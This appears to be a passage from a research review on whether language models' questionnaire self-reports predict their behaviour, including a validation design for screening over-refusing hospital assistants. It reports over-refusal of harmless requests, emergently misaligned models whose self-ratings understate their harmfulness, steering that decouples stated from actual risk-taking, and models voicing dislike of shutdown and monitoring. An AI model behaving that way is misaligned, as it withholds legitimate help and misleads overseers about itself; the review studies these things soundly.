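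Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, also found that questionnaire scores shifted when prompts emphasised social desirability, most of all on suicidal thoughts. They compared questionnaires with projective tests, in which a model responds to newly created ambiguous material or completes sentences. The projective results shifted little in either direction. The projective tests could still detect change, since a long counselling conversation shifted their measure of depression about ten times as much as the questionnaire's. But questionnaires remained competitive at detecting personas whose descriptions used words similar to the items, which is where recognition should help most.

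### Ranked forced choice

In the second half of their experiment, Okada and colleagues used ranked forced choice, which is designed to limit bias toward desirable answers. They paired each of 60 statements with one about a different trait, so that the two differed by no more than 0.18 on a nine-point scale of desirability. The model indicated which statement fitted better and by how much. Only four of the 45 changes were now significant.

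The effect is smaller largely because the format pairs equally attractive statements, so an instruction to look good gives no reason to prefer either one. To check that the format still measured personality, Okada and colleagues correlated the scores with the trait levels they had assigned to the personas. Most correlations were at least 0.50, but they were often lower than with the Likert scale, perhaps partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Like other persona tests, this check shows only that answers follow the prompt.

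*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi et al., 2025) compares rating with ranking, without assigning personas to the models. Six models rated 120 statements on a seven-point Likert scale, then ranked the same statements in groups of three. The ranked scores distinguished better between models and depended less on temperature. The researchers also report that five of the six models answered more consistently when ranking. GPT-4o's consistency score was 0.92 on the ranked test and 0.73 on the Likert scale.

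Those two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ranking is more reliable. The Likert index falls when a model's answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items disagree, and GPT-4o's 0.73 corresponds to an average gap of about 1.9 points after reversal. A model that always chose the midpoint of the scale would score a perfect 1 on this index. The ranked index measures how often a model keeps two statements in the same order when their positions change. It cannot fall below 0.5, and random rankings would score about 0.66 on average.

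The desirability matching was also looser than in the later study, since statements in a group could differ by up to two points on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues gave one point to the top-ranked statement and took one from the bottom-ranked one, or the reverse for reverse-keyed statements. When none of the three statements is reverse-keyed, their points add up to zero, so a high score on one trait has to lower the score on another. The low extraversion scores in the ranked test may partly reflect how strongly models preferred statements about conscientiousness.

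Neither study tested whether ranking improves the prediction of behaviour. If the pull towards desirable answers differs between models for reasons unrelated to behaviour, removing it should make predictions more accurate. But ranking can also hide real differences. If one model is both more careful and more considerate than another, it can score higher on both traits on a Likert scale, yet the two models might give the same answer when asked to choose between "careful" and "considerate". Only other comparisons could then reveal the difference. A fair test would give both formats to the same models and correlate each set of scores with ratings of the models' ordinary replies.

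### Recognising what an item measures

The purpose of most questionnaire items is easy to recognise. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* showed seven models an item and the definition of a construct, and asked whether the item measured it. The paper scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of true matches that the model found. The average F1 was 0.69 for the long values questionnaire and 0.83 for the long Big Five questionnaire.

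When the models judged realistic queries with prewritten replies instead, their average score was 0.09. Answering "yes" every time would have scored roughly 0.12, so the models could barely identify which values and traits the researchers had linked to the replies. Some of those links are probably false, which would make them impossible to recognise, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason.

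The researchers then tested whether items for the same construct received similar scores. They used η², the proportion of the variation in a model's item scores that lies between constructs rather than within them. For example, η² is 1 if two agreeableness items both score 5 and two neuroticism items both score 2, and 0 if each construct has one item at 5 and one at 2. Across eight models, η² averaged 0.526 for the values questionnaire and 0.492 for the Big Five, compared with 0.231 and 0.093 expected from random groupings. The probabilities of the replies clustered by construct no more than expected by chance.

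The replies themselves partly explain this contrast. When people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, their ratings clustered only weakly for values (η² = 0.084, compared with 0.023 expected by chance) and not significantly for traits. The lack of clustering in the models' reply probabilities is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency for values and no evidence of it for traits.

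In a more direct test, the researchers hid what the items measured by rewriting all 84 to describe concrete behaviour instead of naming the trait or value. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Measure | Original items | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, Big Five | 0.492 | 0.241 |
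| Clustering, values | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| Recognition (F1), Big Five | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Recognition (F1), values | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Rank correlation with replies, Big Five | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Rank correlation with replies, values | 0.31 | 0.42 |

For the Big Five, clustering fell in all eight models (p = 0.004), and average clustering above chance fell by almost two-thirds. For values, that average fell by about a third, and clustering fell in only five models (p = 0.078).

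The researchers interpret these results as evidence that obvious wording contributes to coherent answers, with strong evidence for the Big Five and suggestive evidence for values. That is reasonable, but it does not establish that the models answered coherently because they recognised the construct being measured. The rewritten items were also new, so a model could not have memorised them, and removing words such as "forgiving" may have made the desirable answer less obvious. The models could still identify most of the constructs, so the large fall in clustering for the Big Five may have had other causes.

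Another possible cause is that the new items are more specific. For example, a talkative person may not outlast everyone else in a conversation, and a person who values independence may still call a plumber. Even a respondent with stable traits could therefore give more varied answers to such items. No people answered the rewritten questionnaires, so it is unclear whether their answers would also have become less coherent.

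To separate memorisation from recognition, a researcher could add a third set of items that are new but name the trait as openly as the originals. If those items cluster as strongly as the originals, memorisation does not explain the clustering. The researcher could also have people rate how desirable each item sounds, then check whether the construct still explains the answers after adjusting for those ratings. Desirability alone can cause clustering, because nearly every benevolence item sounds better than nearly every power item.

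The increased agreement with replies is the most useful result for prediction. If recognising the construct distorted the original answers, hiding it should bring answers closer to behaviour, and the average correlation with replies did rise for both values and traits. But the researchers report no significance test for the increase, and the reply measure has serious problems. Rewriting items is a promising but unproven way to improve questionnaires.

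### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning could teach a model to describe itself as helpful, open and calm. Han and colleagues tested this by comparing six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. An increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds that a set of answers came from a tuned model by about 4.4. The same increase in agreeableness roughly doubled those odds, while one in neuroticism cut them by about 70 per cent.

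Tuned models also gave less variable answers on every trait except agreeableness. Their scores for self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as in people. In the base models, self-regulation had no reliable relationship with neuroticism.

Some of this improvement may come from a better understanding of the task. Base models cannot reliably answer a questionnaire in the required format, so their answers may vary for reasons unrelated to self-description. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reduces this problem by reading the probabilities of the numbered options directly. It does this for four models before and after tuning, with both the original and the rewritten items. The table shows the average clustering.

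| Items | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Values, original | 0.417 | 0.613 |
| Values, rewritten | 0.453 | 0.447 |
| Big Five, original | 0.379 | 0.361 |
| Big Five, rewritten | 0.192 | 0.163 |

For values, tuning strengthened clustering on the original items but not on the rewritten ones. The effect of tuning was smaller on the rewritten items in all four models (p = 0.0625, the lowest possible with four pairs). Tuning seems to have taught these models to respond more strongly to a value when they could easily recognise it, rather than giving them a self-description that holds however the question is worded.

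The models must have learned most of the pattern in their Big Five answers during pretraining, because the answers clustered about as strongly before instruction tuning as after it, and rewriting the items halved the clustering in both cases. The models may have memorised the items or learned which descriptions of people usually go together. Instruction tuning may still raise or lower the scores for particular traits, but it is not needed to make the answers coherent.

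### Learned answers can still be accurate

A model's answers can be learned and still be true. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of examples of correcting users' mistakes, and also on conversations in which it describes itself as honest. Training has then shaped both its behaviour and its answer to an honesty item, and the answer may predict the behaviour well.

A model may recognise what a questionnaire item measures and still answer it accurately. People can tell that "has a forgiving nature" is about kindness, and their answers to such items still predict some of what they do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* argues that answers cluster largely because the items' wording is obvious, rather than because the model has stable dispositions. But a model could both recognise the wording and have stable dispositions. Evidence of a learned answer pattern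 means that coherent answers are no longer a reason to trust a score. Only a comparison with behaviour can show whether the score predicts anything.

The same study offers such a comparison for instruction tuning, which should have changed answers and behaviour in the same direction if it shaped them together. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons across the four models, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding measures of the models' replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

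For all ten values, tuning changed the reply profiles of different models in similar ways, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78. But the changes in a model's replies did not match the changes in its own questionnaire answers (an average of −0.10). Tuning also did not consistently bring a model's reply and questionnaire profiles closer together. Their average rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 for values but fell from 0.53 to 0.28 for traits.

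This is weak evidence against the idea that tuning shaped answers and behaviour together. With only ten values and four models, an average similarity of −0.10 is compatible with a weak positive match. The similar changes in replies might also have little to do with values. If tuning changed the probability that models assign to long or informal replies, scores for the same values would shift in every model, because all the models were scored on the same prewritten text.

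The size of the changes also differed between models. Tuning changed Gemma 3 4B's questionnaire profile much more (a rank correlation of 0.15 with the base model) than its reply profile (0.73). In Gemma 3 27B, the reply profile changed more (0.62) than the questionnaire profile (0.88). A developer who used only the questionnaire to check the effects of tuning would have overestimated the change in the smaller model's replies and underestimated it in the larger model's.

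## Changing behaviour by training and asking again

A correlation between released models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour does not show what causes it, because the models differ in many ways. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compares base and instruction-tuned models, which has a similar weakness because instruction tuning changes many habits at once. An experiment gives more control. The researcher fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, until it behaves in a known way. The examples never describe the behaviour. The researcher then asks the model about itself in a new conversation. If its answers have changed to match, they carry information about the trained behaviour.

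Training a model into an unusual habit also helps to expose generic answers, because a description of a typical assistant will be wrong about that model. *Strangers to Themselves* showed models the exact items from nine evaluations and asked them to predict their own rates of behaviour. The predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", so the models seemed to be describing a typical assistant.

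### Predicting single answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. For example, they gave a model the start of a Wikipedia sentence and recorded how it continued. In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They also asked whether it would answer with an even number, and whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning first.

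Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on datasets it had not seen in training.

In one experiment, models were trained to predict their own behaviour and one another's. After training on the same record of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted that behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy and GPT-4o with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so greater general ability in one of them cannot explain the advantage. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

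*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from inherent differences between two models rather than from introspection. For example, under the mechanism that Binder and colleagues propose, Llama may internally produce the continuation and read off its second character, whereas GPT-4o has to imitate Llama. Llama would then have an advantage without knowing anything about its general habits. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged self-access mixed, citing a study in which models' statements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

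In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own answers and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. They then asked it to predict its answers again. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. The predictions had partly changed with the behaviour, although most were still wrong.

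The method failed on the kinds of behaviour that questionnaires usually cover. When models predicted the length of a reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when challenged, but GPT-4o, trained on the record of Llama's behaviour, was 76.5 per cent accurate.

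*Strangers to Themselves* repeated the self-prediction training on four newer models and found the same limit. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its reported and actual rates of behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. For Qwen3 30B, accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent and the correlation from 0.13 to 0.20. The paper suggests that a model can learn to predict a single answer because the answer is present in the computation that produces it, while a rate across many situations is not present in any one computation. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why training on single answers does not help with questionnaire items that begin "I tend to".

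Training models directly on their own rates helped more, but it also changed their behaviour. On a test of discrimination, it raised the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.41. Gemma also became more typical, so the correlation between its behaviour and other models' average behaviour rose by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as self-knowledge. There was no consistent gain on the other evaluations.

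### Describing a trained habit

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in a particular way, without training them to predict their own behaviour, and then asked them about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to make risky decisions, which answered "Risk-seeking" when asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure.

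In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of these experiments on open models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer, for instance, a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to write programs with security flaws, and Gemma 2 27B to play a game in which it gets a user to say a target word without using the word or revealing the aim. The table shows how often the models' answers matched their training.

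| Trained habit | Example of a question | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Does the model prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Insecure code | How secure is its code, from 0 to 100? | 82% |
| Making users say "ring" | Which of ten listed words does it want the user to say? | 72% |
| Making users say "spring" | Which film title contains the word it wants the user to say? | 68% |

Most questions required a single word or number, so they resembled questionnaire items. The word game also had more open questions, such as describing a situation in which the target word would naturally come up.

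Bozoukov and colleagues do not report how the models answered before training, which matters because a model choosing between two options might say "risk" fairly often without any training. Another of their experiments provides a rough substitute. They reproduced most of the effect by adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the original model's internal activity. With vectors optimised for this purpose, the shares of matching answers were 100, 87, 66 and 61 per cent. When they used the vectors from risky choices with the questions about code, only 18 to 22 per cent of answers matched. Vectors from insecure code produced 10 or 11 per cent on the questions about risk. The high scores therefore depended on the particular habit, not on the questions alone.

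Atticus Wang and colleagues earlier showed that a model could learn to make risky choices through a single vector and still describe itself as risk-seeking. This is good evidence that one small internal change can affect both choices and self-descriptions. Researchers disagree about what the change represents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes the result at least partly to an introspective mechanism, while Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts.

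### Association, resemblance and stored facts

A simpler possibility is that a model trained to choose thousands of gambles might answer "risk" whenever the word is an option, whoever the question is about. A researcher could test this by asking the same question about a cautious pensioner, or about AI assistants in general. If the model calls them risk-seeking too, its answer is not specifically about itself.

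The questions may also resemble the training examples. In one question, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that someone has fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, then ask which way. This identifies the subject and source of the habit, which a Big Five item about being a reliable worker does not. The objection applies less to the film-title question in the word game, because naming a film has little in common with playing the game.

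An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain by association. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using random weights for each option's attributes. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's rent three times as much weight as its size. They then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. A model could not work out these weights from a general association with rent or size.

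In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the weights behind the two trained models' choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. The trained models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guesses based on common preferences cannot explain the higher correlations. The choices and reports came from separate conversations, so the models could not infer their weights by reading their earlier choices.

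Fine-tuning may still have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieved without observing how it makes decisions. This possibility matters more for a theory of introspection than for prediction, since a stored fact is just as useful for prediction while it remains true. However, later training could change the behaviour but leave the old self-description in place.

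### Reversing the training

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions follow their behaviour as they become misaligned and are then realigned. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

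The harmfulness test used 320 prompts written to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. An LLM judge scored ten replies to each prompt, and only the worst reply counted. In the self-assessments, the models described themselves on six dimensions, including harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest, using four answer formats. All scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes.

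| Measure | Original | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rated harmfulness, trivia | Near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Harmful replies, code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Self-rated harmfulness, code | Near 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the models' harmfulness. The trivia models were more harmful and had higher self-ratings. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But these were versions of just three related models, and much of the correlation comes from the large difference between training stages.

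Another possible explanation for the trivia result is that a model trained to give false answers falsely calls itself harmful, just as it might name the wrong capital of France. This would not explain the code models' self-descriptions, because their training contained no false answers to questions. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that harmful training may also teach a model to describe itself as harmful without any introspection.

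After corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell much further than their measured harmfulness. Someone who relied on the self-ratings could have concluded that the models had almost recovered. Part of this gap may come from measuring harmfulness by only the worst of ten replies. A model that gives a harmful reply 5 per cent of the time has about a 40 per cent chance of giving at least one in ten independent replies. That would not explain why the smallest code model's self-rating fell after corrective training while its harmfulness rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

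### Standard questionnaires and smaller differences

Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scaled the results so that −0.5 meant the strongest agreement with the original model's moral orientation and +0.5 meant the opposite orientation. After harmful training, the trivia models' score rose from −0.17 to 0.09. The code models' score fell from −0.17 to −0.29, even though their replies had become more harmful.

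The questionnaire measures moral priorities, not harmfulness, so its scores did not have to track how harmful the replies were. The code models also often produced irrelevant output, such as programming instructions, which adds noise. Even so, the models' answers to direct questions about being harmful revealed a change that would have looked like an improvement on a standard questionnaire.

Tosato et al. cite Betley et al. and Binder et al. among the evidence that self-report scores correlate with behaviour. That conclusion is too broad for choosing between released models, because Binder et al. asked models about single answers and Betley et al. asked about habits they had deliberately trained.

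Detecting a change caused by training is also easier than ranking different models, because a before-and-after comparison uses the same model. Suppose each percentage point of refusals adds 0.02 to a caution score on a five-point scale. Training that raises one model's refusal rate from 10 to 90 per cent would then raise its score by 1.6 points, which almost any study would detect.

Now suppose that released models' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Refusals then contribute 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points to the standard deviation of their scores. If models also differ by 0.4 points for unrelated reasons, such as how readily they use the ends of the scale, the correlation between scores and refusals is

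0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.24.

The same questionnaire would easily pass the training experiment and still rank released models poorly, so passing does not contradict the weak or null results across released models.

### Training the answers instead

The reverse experiment is to change a model's answers by training and check whether its behaviour also changes. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a model to give cautious answers to a questionnaire, without showing it any examples of cautious behaviour, and then measure how it handles open-ended tasks. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses this kind of design, training models on survey material built from 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and then testing them on new survey questions and separate measures of behaviour. The new questions are needed to distinguish a general change in self-description from memorised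 answers.

If a developer trains a model on questionnaire answers and its score changes but its behaviour does not, the questionnaire could still have been valid before the training, just as a thermometer may have been accurate before someone pushed up its needle. But the score would no longer be trustworthy after the training.

A change in behaviour can also be a side effect of the training format. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that training a model on survey answers made it less accurate and less certain on almost all of 15 randomly chosen topics in a general knowledge test. The survey and the test both used lettered options, and the paper suggests that the training interfered with how the model chooses letters. A researcher who measured behaviour with multiple-choice dilemmas could mistake this effect for a change in values. A comparison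 model trained on unrelated survey questions in the same format would help tell the two apart.

Training on other kinds of self-description has had mixed effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a study that fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models began to express sadness about shutdown and a dislike of monitoring, neither of which the training text mentioned, but they remained cooperative on practical tasks. By contrast, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports effects on measures including how much a model claims in a negotiation. Self-description and behaviour therefore sometimes change together, but not always.

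In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran both the forward and the reverse experiment with steering vectors instead of training. They studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with the Columbia Card Task and a similar game in which the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with the Big Five Inventory and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about willingness to take specific risks. The table gives median effects relative to the spread of effects from random vectors. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 to count as more than noise.

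| Source of the vector | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed the models' self-reports but not their behaviour. None of the 40 tests of these vectors on behaviour exceeded the threshold, and applying the vectors more strongly did not help. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed behaviour but not self-reports. Only the instructions changed both, and about two-thirds of their effect on behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers.

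Steering models with a vector built from their own choices did not change their questionnaire answers. This seems to conflict with the risky-choice experiments, in which one vector was enough for a model to call itself risk-seeking, but the vectors and the questions differed. Kocielnik and colleagues built their vector by comparing game boards on which a model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few, so it may encode how favourable a board is rather than a taste for risk. Also, only 7 per cent of its effect remained in the other game. The questionnaires asked about personality and everyday risks, while Bozoukov and colleagues asked directly about risk preferences and lottery choices.

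Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed answers. They could make a model report more willingness to take risks while taking fewer, or the opposite, by reversing one of the two vectors. This worked for 69 to 89 per cent of such combinations, depending on the model.

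## Designing a validation study

Training can change a model's answers to a questionnaire without changing its behaviour, so anyone who wants to rely on a questionnaire has to test it on the models and tasks they care about. Suppose an organisation advises hospitals on chat assistants, and its clinicians have time to test only a third of new models in depth. The organisation wants to know whether a caution questionnaire can help choose that third by screening out models that refuse too many harmless requests.

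### The claim and the items

The study tests the claim that, among models a hospital could deploy, those with higher caution scores refuse a larger share of harmless requests. The claim is about differences between models, so the study needs many models rather than many personas or settings.

Items should describe the behaviour closely without inviting a denial. Contreras avoided asking models whether they did anything "unnecessarily", because every model disagrees with such items, and instead wrote "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable". Contreras also ruled out items that ask a model to compare itself with other models, because these would measure the model's idea of itself rather than its behaviour.

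For hospitals, an item can name the situation, such as "When a nurse asks at what dose paracetamol becomes dangerous, I tend to withhold the figure". A second version can hide what is being measured by not hinting at refusal or risk, such as the reverse-keyed item "My replies about medicines contain specific figures". Both versions should be new and equally specific, so that memorised wording or extra detail cannot explain a difference between them. Twenty items of each kind, half of them reverse-keyed, would be a reasonable start.

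### Models and requests

A study of 60 models from 20 developers would be large by the standards of this field. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so the analysis should treat them as a cluster. The researchers should record the exact version of every model. Einwiller and colleagues warn that a company can replace a proprietary model without notice, in which case the questionnaire and the tasks might test different systems.

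The questionnaire and the tasks should be given in separate conversations, because a model's earlier answers can affect its later behaviour in the same conversation. Both should use the system prompt that hospitals plan to use. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, found noticeably different refusal rates for the same model under three system prompts. A prompt that stressed scrutiny led to more refusals than one that stressed helpfulness in some models but made little difference in others, so changing the prompt could also change how the models rank.

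Each model then answers 400 harmless requests in its own words, once each. Adding more requests is better than repeating the same ones. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, models nearly always answered a given request or nearly always refused it, and almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent for any model, so asking again would add little.

Some requests can come from public tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured unnecessary refusals with 962 prompts from OR-Bench, which cover ten sensitive subjects, and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) included multi-turn conversations in which context makes a request harmless. But developers may have trained their models on public prompts, so clinicians should write at least a quarter of the requests themselves. The set should include sensitive questions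 in plain language and innocent questions with alarming words, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) identifies as a trigger for over-refusal.

A pilot with models outside the study would show whether the requests provoke any refusals. The "borderline" requests in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* were refused only 0.3 per cent of the time, which leaves almost nothing to predict. Choosing requests that pilot models refused solves this problem but inflates the refusal rate, so some requests should remain a random sample of what hospital staff ask. The researchers also need clearly harmful requests, because otherwise a model that answers everything would look ideal.

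### Raters and the definition of refusal

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counted both kinds of refusal. The same method could label all 24,000 replies here. People would then rate a subset to check the labels.

The definition of refusal matters because models refuse in different ways. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted its own refusals 88.9 per cent of the time when partial refusals counted as refusals, but 56.8 per cent when they did not. The result for Llama 3.1 405B barely changed, from 80.0 to 79.7 per cent, because it rarely gave partial refusals. A definition that ignores partial refusals would therefore make some developers' models look more willing to help than others.

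*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a five-step scale that a validation study could use. It runs from a full answer (1), through partial help (2) and a clear refusal (3), to a reply that refuses even safe related requests (5). Steps 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether the model cites a policy, which makes no difference to a nurse who needs an answer. The main analysis could count replies at 3 or above as refusals, and a second analysis could also include those at 2.

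Three people rating each of 600 replies would cost about US$750 at the rate Contreras paid, though clinicians would charge far more. At least half of the replies should be ones the classifier labelled as refusals, since a random sample would contain few. The researchers can weight the results to correct for this oversampling. They should also check whether the classifier makes more mistakes with some developers' models than with others, because unequal errors would distort the ranking.

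### The analysis plan and the smallest useful correlation

Two versions of the questionnaire, two definitions of refusal and three system prompts give 12 possible correlations. If all 12 were truly zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one appearing significant. The researchers should therefore choose one main combination before collecting any data and treat the others as exploratory. Contreras registered a plan in advance and listed every departure from it. In one substantial departure, Contreras settled on five constructs after comparing several solutions, although the planned method for choosing the number had indicated 19.

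The plan should also state the smallest correlation that would make the questionnaire useful. Correlations found in people are a poor basis for this threshold. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites values of about 0 to 0.20, and a questionnaire that matched them could still be almost useless for choosing a model.

It is better to base the threshold on the decision the questionnaire will inform. The second column of the table gives the chance that the questionnaire correctly orders two random models by refusal rate, assuming that scores and refusal rates are both normally distributed. To show how many good models the organisation would lose, the last column gives the share of the least-refusing third that it would keep if it selected the third with the lowest caution scores.

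| Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Least-refusing models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.40 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 66% |

Refusal rates are often skewed, with many low values and a few high ones, so researchers should also count the correctly ordered pairs in their own data.

Suppose the organisation will accept losing half of the good models but no more, which makes 0.40 the smallest useful correlation. With 60 independent models, the whole 95 per cent interval would lie above 0.40 only if the observed correlation were at least about 0.59, and below 0.40 only if it were at most about 0.16. If resemblance within developers reduces the 60 models to the equivalent of 40, these limits become 0.63 and 0.10. A result between the limits would be inconclusive. Even with 60 independent models, a questionnaire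 with a true correlation of 0.60 would reach the upper limit only about half the time.

The researchers can correct the correlation for noise in the measured refusal rates. They should not correct it for noise in the questionnaire scores, because the organisation would have to use the noisy scores.

### What the score adds

A caution score is useful only if it improves predictions based on what the organisation already knows about a model, such as its developer, size and release date. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. If small models both score higher on caution and refuse more, the score may just be an indirect measure of size. For example, if the score and the refusal rate correlate at 0.50, but each correlates at 0.70 with size, their partial correlation after adjusting for size is only 0.02.

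Contreras's data are somewhat reassuring on this point. A model's size, architecture and developer's region did not reliably predict how it described itself, although the groups were too small to rule out moderate effects.

To measure incremental validity, the researchers fit one formula that predicts refusal rates from developer, size and release date, and a second that also includes the caution score. They then compare the two formulas on models they left out of the fitting. A formula with many terms can fit known models well by chance, but that does not help it with new ones. The usual measure of success is

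R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²,

where the average comes from the models used in the fitting. A perfect formula scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one is negative.

When Einwiller and colleagues left out each of their 14 models in turn, the median R² was 0.35, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.67. Their formula used only benchmark scores, so the result does not show whether those scores predict better than knowing the developer does.

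Which models to leave out when fitting the formula depends on how the organisation will use the questionnaire. If it wants to predict the behaviour of a familiar developer's next release, the researchers can leave out one model at a time, which keeps the developer's other models in the fitting data. To test predictions about a new developer's models, they have to leave out all of a developer's models together. They should also fit the formula to older models and test it on newer ones, since the organisation will be using it on new releases.

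### Two traits and two methods

A caution score might also correlate with refusals for reasons unrelated to caution. A multitrait-multimethod table, a design by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, helps detect this by comparing at least two traits, each measured with at least two methods. In this example, the questionnaire measures caution and verbosity, and an LLM judge rates both in the models' replies. The judge should rate verbosity on requests that no model refuses, because refusals are usually short. The numbers below are invented.

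| Correlation between | If the questionnaire works | If only the method is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Caution score and refusals | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity score and judged verbosity | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Caution score and verbosity score | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Refusals and judged verbosity | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Caution score and judged verbosity | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity score and refusals | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, explains how to read such a table. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the different traits share a method. The correlations in the first column meet this standard. In the second column, neither questionnaire score predicts the matching behaviour. The two questionnaire scores correlate with each other because some models agree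 with everything, and the two behaviour measures correlate because the judge treats long-winded replies as partial refusals.

The table can also show a third pattern, in which the caution score predicts verbosity as accurately as it predicts refusals. The score might then be useful for prediction, but it would measure something broader than caution, such as how old or capable a model is.

Contreras's results for guardedness and verbosity fit neither column. The two questionnaire scores were almost unrelated (0.06), so a shared method does not seem to be the problem. The guardedness scores still did not match the human ratings, though the verbosity scores may have.

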